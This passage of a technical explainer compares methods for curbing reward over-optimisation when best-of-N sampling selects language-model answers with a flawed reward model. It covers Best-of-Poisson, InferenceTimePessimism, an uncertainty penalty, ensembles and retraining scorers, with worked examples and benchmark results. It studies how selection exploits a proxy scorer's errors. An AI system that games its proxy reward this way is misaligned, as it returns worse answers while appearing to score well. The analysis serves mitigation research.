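Best-of-Poisson has one setting, μ. For each request, it draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. With μ = 15, it generates 16 answers on average, usually between 12 and 20.

Khalaf and colleagues designed Best-of-Poisson to approximate the distribution that gives the highest average proxy reward for a given KL divergence, because sampling from that distribution exactly is impractical. When they express scores as ranks, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the ideal distribution's at the same average score.

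This accuracy concerns the proxy reward, so it doesn't protect against the scorer's mistakes. A random sample size also behaves much like a fixed one. With an average of 16 samples, the winner is at the 93.8th percentile on average, compared with the 94.1st for best-of-16. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, the true reward of Best-of-Poisson rose and then fell as μ increased, so a developer needs graded examples to choose μ.

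Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, describe its improvement over best-of-N as limited. They suggest this is because best-of-N already keeps KL divergence low unless N grows exponentially.

### Weights that grow slowly with the score

Soft best-of-N protects poorly against a rare answer with an enormous score. Suppose the generator nearly always writes one of the four answers in the table, each equally often, but once in 10,000 draws it writes nonsense that scores 8. At λ = 2, the nonsense has a weight of e^16, or about 8.9 million, while the other answers have an average weight of 21. In a very large sample, soft best-of-N would return nonsense about 98% of the time.

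Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism, in which an answer's weight grows only in proportion to its score. It aims for the distribution of answers that maximises

average score − b × χ² divergence

where b is the strength of the penalty. Like KL divergence, χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the selected answers have moved from the generator's own distribution. It is half the average of (ratio − 1)² over the generator's answers, where the ratio is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. Squaring makes it very expensive to raise a rare answer's probability many thousandfold.

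The program approximates this distribution in two stages. The first is the normalising step:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight (score − c)/b, or zero if its score is below the cut-off c. Set c so that the weights average 1.

The second is rejection sampling:

1. Draw a fresh answer and calculate its weight with the same c and b.
2. Accept it with probability weight/M, where M is the weight of an answer with the highest possible score.
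3. If the program rejects it, try again with another fresh answer, up to N times.
4. If it rejects all N, return one further answer without any selection.

Normalising the weights to average 1 makes them the ratios used in the χ² divergence. An answer with a weight of 2 should then appear twice as often as it does in the generator's unaided output.

In the wine example, b = 0.5 gives a cut-off of 0.75. The long answer has a weight of 2.7, the short one 1.3, and the other two zero. In the long run, the program returns the long answer 67.5% of the time and the short one 32.5%. The average true reward is 7.65. The nonsense has a weight of only 14.5, so it makes up about 0.15% of the answers returned.

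### Why extra samples can't break the guarantee

In best-of-N, drawing more candidates also strengthens selection, whereas in InferenceTimePessimism b alone sets how strong selection is. More samples make its estimate of the cut-off more accurate and make rejection sampling less likely to reject every candidate. If 8 is the highest possible score in the example, M is 14.5, and the program accepts one fresh answer in 14.5 on average. The chance that it rejects them all is 32% with 16 fresh answers and 1% with 64.

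The weights also limit how much the scorer's mistakes can matter. Let ε be the typical size of its errors on the generator's ordinary answers, measured as the square root of the average squared error. The average error on the returned answers is then at most

ε × √(average squared weight)

In the wine example this comes to about 1.5ε, however large N is. For best-of-N, where the weight at rank u is N × u^(N−1), the same calculation gives ε × N/√(2N − 1). This is about 22ε for N = 1,000 and keeps growing with N.

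Huang and colleagues turn this reasoning into a guarantee. They compare the method with any other way of producing answers, such as one that favours the best answers. Up to a constant factor, the average true reward of InferenceTimePessimism falls short of the alternative's by at most

√C × ε + b × C + ε²/b

C measures how far the alternative departs from the generator. It is the ratio of the alternative's probability for an answer to the generator's, averaged over answers drawn from the alternative. The second term is the loss from an overly strong penalty, and the third is the loss from over-optimisation. N doesn't appear, so increasing it doesn't change the guarantee once N is large enough for the two stages to work.

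The guarantee is only a lower bound on the true reward, which can still fall towards that bound. Huang and colleagues note that performance may decline as N grows if a smaller search happened to exceed the guaranteed level.

The floor can also be too low to be useful. With ε = 0.1 and C = 4, the best choice is b = 0.05, which makes each of the three terms 0.2. If the developer sets b ten times too low, the third term alone becomes 2, which makes the floor useless when true rewards run from 0 to 1. The ideal b depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know. Huang and colleagues found that tuning b was important for good results.

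In tests on GSM8K with several generators and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell while its proxy reward kept rising. With InferenceTimePessimism, accuracy didn't fall, and the proxy reward stopped rising once N was large enough. According to Yu, Wu and Block, however, the method struggled to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N for most combinations of generator and scorer.

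### How many samples the guarantee needs

Huang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for best-of-N at its optimal N. It is weaker than the one for InferenceTimePessimism but requires fewer samples. The table shows how the requirements scale with the scorer's error, leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of C.

| Scorer's typical error | Best-of-N: samples | Best-of-N: guaranteed loss | InferenceTimePessimism: samples | InferenceTimePessimism: guaranteed loss |
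|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.22 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 22 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

These figures are rates of growth, not recommended settings. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed by any method with the stronger guarantee grows at least as fast as one divided by the error. They also show that a well-tuned best-of-N can nearly match that guarantee when no answer's probability has to rise very much.

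Because of its second stage, InferenceTimePessimism can generate and score about twice as many answers as best-of-N with the same N, although it usually stops sooner because it returns the first answer it accepts. The normalising step only has to sort the scores. The method needs no labels to run, but tuning b by results requires graded answers.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block argue that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative. It limits departures from the generator's distribution whether or not the scorer is wrong about the answers involved, so it can pass over unusual answers that really are better. Block is an author of both papers. The alternative he proposes with Yu and Wu, called caution, lowers the scores of individual answers:

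1. Sample answers from the generator on a set of training prompts. They need no grades.
2. Run the frozen reward model on each answer and record its internal numbers at a chosen layer.
3. Train a second, usually smaller network to predict those numbers from the same text.
4. When a user makes a request, compare the second network's prediction with the reward model's actual numbers for each candidate. The squared difference is the uncertainty.
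5. Subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from each score and return the answer with the highest result.

The network should predict well on familiar kinds of answers and badly on unfamiliar ones. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers encourage exploration by rewarding a program for reaching situations that a network predicts badly. Caution uses the prediction error as a penalty instead of a reward.

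The table adds invented uncertainties to the wine example and subtracts them in full.

| Answer | Proxy reward | Uncertainty | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with a useless step | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Short and correct | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Dry cleaner | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bleach | −0.8 | 0.9 | −1.7 |

The short answer now wins, and the user gets a true reward of 9. The penalty only works here because the overrated answer is also the unfamiliar one. If generators often recommended white wine, the uncertainty would be low and the long answer would still win. Too strong a penalty also does harm. Multiplying the uncertainties by 12 would make "Take it to a dry cleaner" win, because it is the most familiar answer.

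### How well caution worked

Yu, Wu and Block used a three-billion-parameter Llama generator and the OpenAssistant reward model, with N from 1 to 512. They trained the second network only on GSM8K prompts, but also tested it on 500 harder maths problems from MATH and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

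| Selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

At N = 512, caution raised accuracy on GSM8K by 9.6 points. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative and compares caution at its best N with the reward model at N = 512. Accuracy with caution still fell from its peak, by 1.5 points on GSM8K and 7.5 points on BigBench-Hard.

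Ignoring the reward model entirely worked best on both harder sets, and almost as well as the combination on GSM8K. This suggests that much of the gain comes from choosing typical answers, with little help from the reward model. Formatting may explain part of the gain, because the prompts asked for the final answer in a particular form, and in the researchers' examples the reward model gave higher scores to wordy answers that weren't in that form. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty filters out badly formatted answers. A short program could do that with very little computation, so a fairer test would apply such a filter to every method first.

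Accuracy depended on what the second network was trained to predict. When the researchers trained it to predict the outputs of a random network, as some exploration methods do, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 74.9% at the strongest mixed setting, compared with 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's own internal numbers. Full-sized versions of the second network had about half the prediction error of smaller ones but gave lower accuracy, apparently because they also predicted well on unusual answers.

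According to Yu, Wu and Block, calculating the uncertainty takes roughly as much compute as scoring. If it takes exactly as much, best-of-64 with a generator and scorer of equal size goes from 128 to 192 times the compute of a single answer. The smaller version of the second network should need less. The strength of the penalty also needs tuning, although settings from 0.6 to 0.8 all worked well on GSM8K, on a scale from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only).

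Yu, Wu and Block also prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting. They assume that the true reward depends on a few features of an answer, the scorer rates those features perfectly, and all its errors come from other features that the penalty can detect. The proof doesn't cover familiar answers that the scorer rates too highly.

### Combining several scorers

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a flawed scorer, no selection method can guarantee a loss smaller than a quarter of √C × ε in the worst case, even with unlimited compute. To lower that limit, a developer needs a more accurate scorer (smaller ε) or a generator with better coverage (smaller C).

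An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, usually trained separately. The program can average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty when they differ. Suppose three models give the long answer 2.8, 2.5 and 1.0, and the short one 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3. Averaging selects the long answer, 2.1 against 1.4, but taking the lowest score selects the short one, 1.3 against 1.0. If all three models were biased towards long answers and gave this one 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0, it would win under either rule.

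An ensemble cannot remove errors that all its members share. Let s be the share of the error variance that they have in common. Averaging m scorers reduces the standard deviation of the error from σ to

σ × √(s + (1 − s)/m)

If half the variance is shared, five scorers reduce the error by 23%, and no number of scorers can reduce it by more than 29%. Scorers trained on the same comparisons are likely to share much of their variance, because each learns the same labellers' habits.

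Ensembles were among the first remedies researchers tried. In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles help mitigate over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce it but don't eliminate it. Yu, Wu and Block consider ensembles impractical for many developers, because a good reward model can take about as much compute to train as the language model it starts from.

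An ensemble of m equal scorers also multiplies the scoring compute by m. Best-of-N then takes N × (1 + m × Ps/Pg) times the compute of a single answer. With five 8B scorers and an 8B generator, best-of-64 takes 384 times the compute of one answer, compared with 128 for a single scorer. The same compute would cover 192 answers with one scorer, but the extra answers could make over-optimisation worse. Scorers that share most of their layers would need less compute but would probably share more errors.

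### Training on the generator's own answers

A scorer can also make mistakes because it was trained on answers from a different model than the one it judges. Huang and colleagues note that developers can reduce the scorer's error, ε, by training it on answers from the generator it will judge, using either grades or human comparisons. Snell and colleagues switched to training on their own generator's solutions after their first process reward model proved easy to exploit.

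This requires new labels but adds no compute when the scorer judges a user's request. It also directly lowers ε in Huang and colleagues' guarantee, and halving ε halves the smallest loss the method can guarantee. The developer may have to repeat the work after changing the generator.

A scorer trained on ordinary samples still makes rare mistakes, because those samples include few of the answers that a large search would select. Cobbe et al. and Gao et al. both trained their scorers on the generator's own answers, and large searches still led to worse answers.

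A developer could instead collect labels for the answers that score highest in large searches, and train the reward model on them. But the corrected model could then give its highest scores to answers with a different kind of mistake, so the developer would have to search again and label the new top answers.

### Protection, lost gains and cost

| Method | Protection | Good answers it may lose | Extra compute per request | Labels and tuning |
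|---|---|---|---|---|
| HedgeTune | Good if future requests resemble the graded ones | Those that only a larger search would find | None | True rewards for a large sample |
| Label-free early stopping | Partial | Few in the tests | None; saved 21% to 32% at the largest limit | No labels |
| Soft best-of-N | Weak against rare, very high scores | The top answer, whenever the random choice passes over it | None | True rewards to choose λ |
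| Best-of-Poisson | Similar to best-of-N | Similar to best-of-N | None | True rewards to choose μ |
| InferenceTimePessimism | A floor that doesn't fall as N grows | Unusual answers that are better | Up to about twice as many answers | No labels to run; b needs tuning |
| Caution | Strong on GSM8K, incomplete elsewhere | Unusual answers that are better | Roughly one more scoring pass | Prompts without grades; penalty needs tuning |
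| Ensemble of m scorers | Only against errors that the members don't share | With the minimum rule, those that one member underrates | m times the scoring | m trained scorers |
| Training on the generator's answers | Better on ordinary answers, limited on rare ones | None by design | None | New labels for each generator |

More elaborate methods should have to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. In the caution experiment on GSM8K, reducing N from 512 to its best value would have raised the reward model's accuracy by 7.8 points, most of the 9.6 that caution added at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model alone reached 17.3% at its best N, while the reward model combined with caution reached 11.0% at N = 512. These best values of N were chosen using the test results, so a developer choosing N in advance would probably do somewhat worse. But a smaller N also reduces the compute used on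 every request, while caution increases it.
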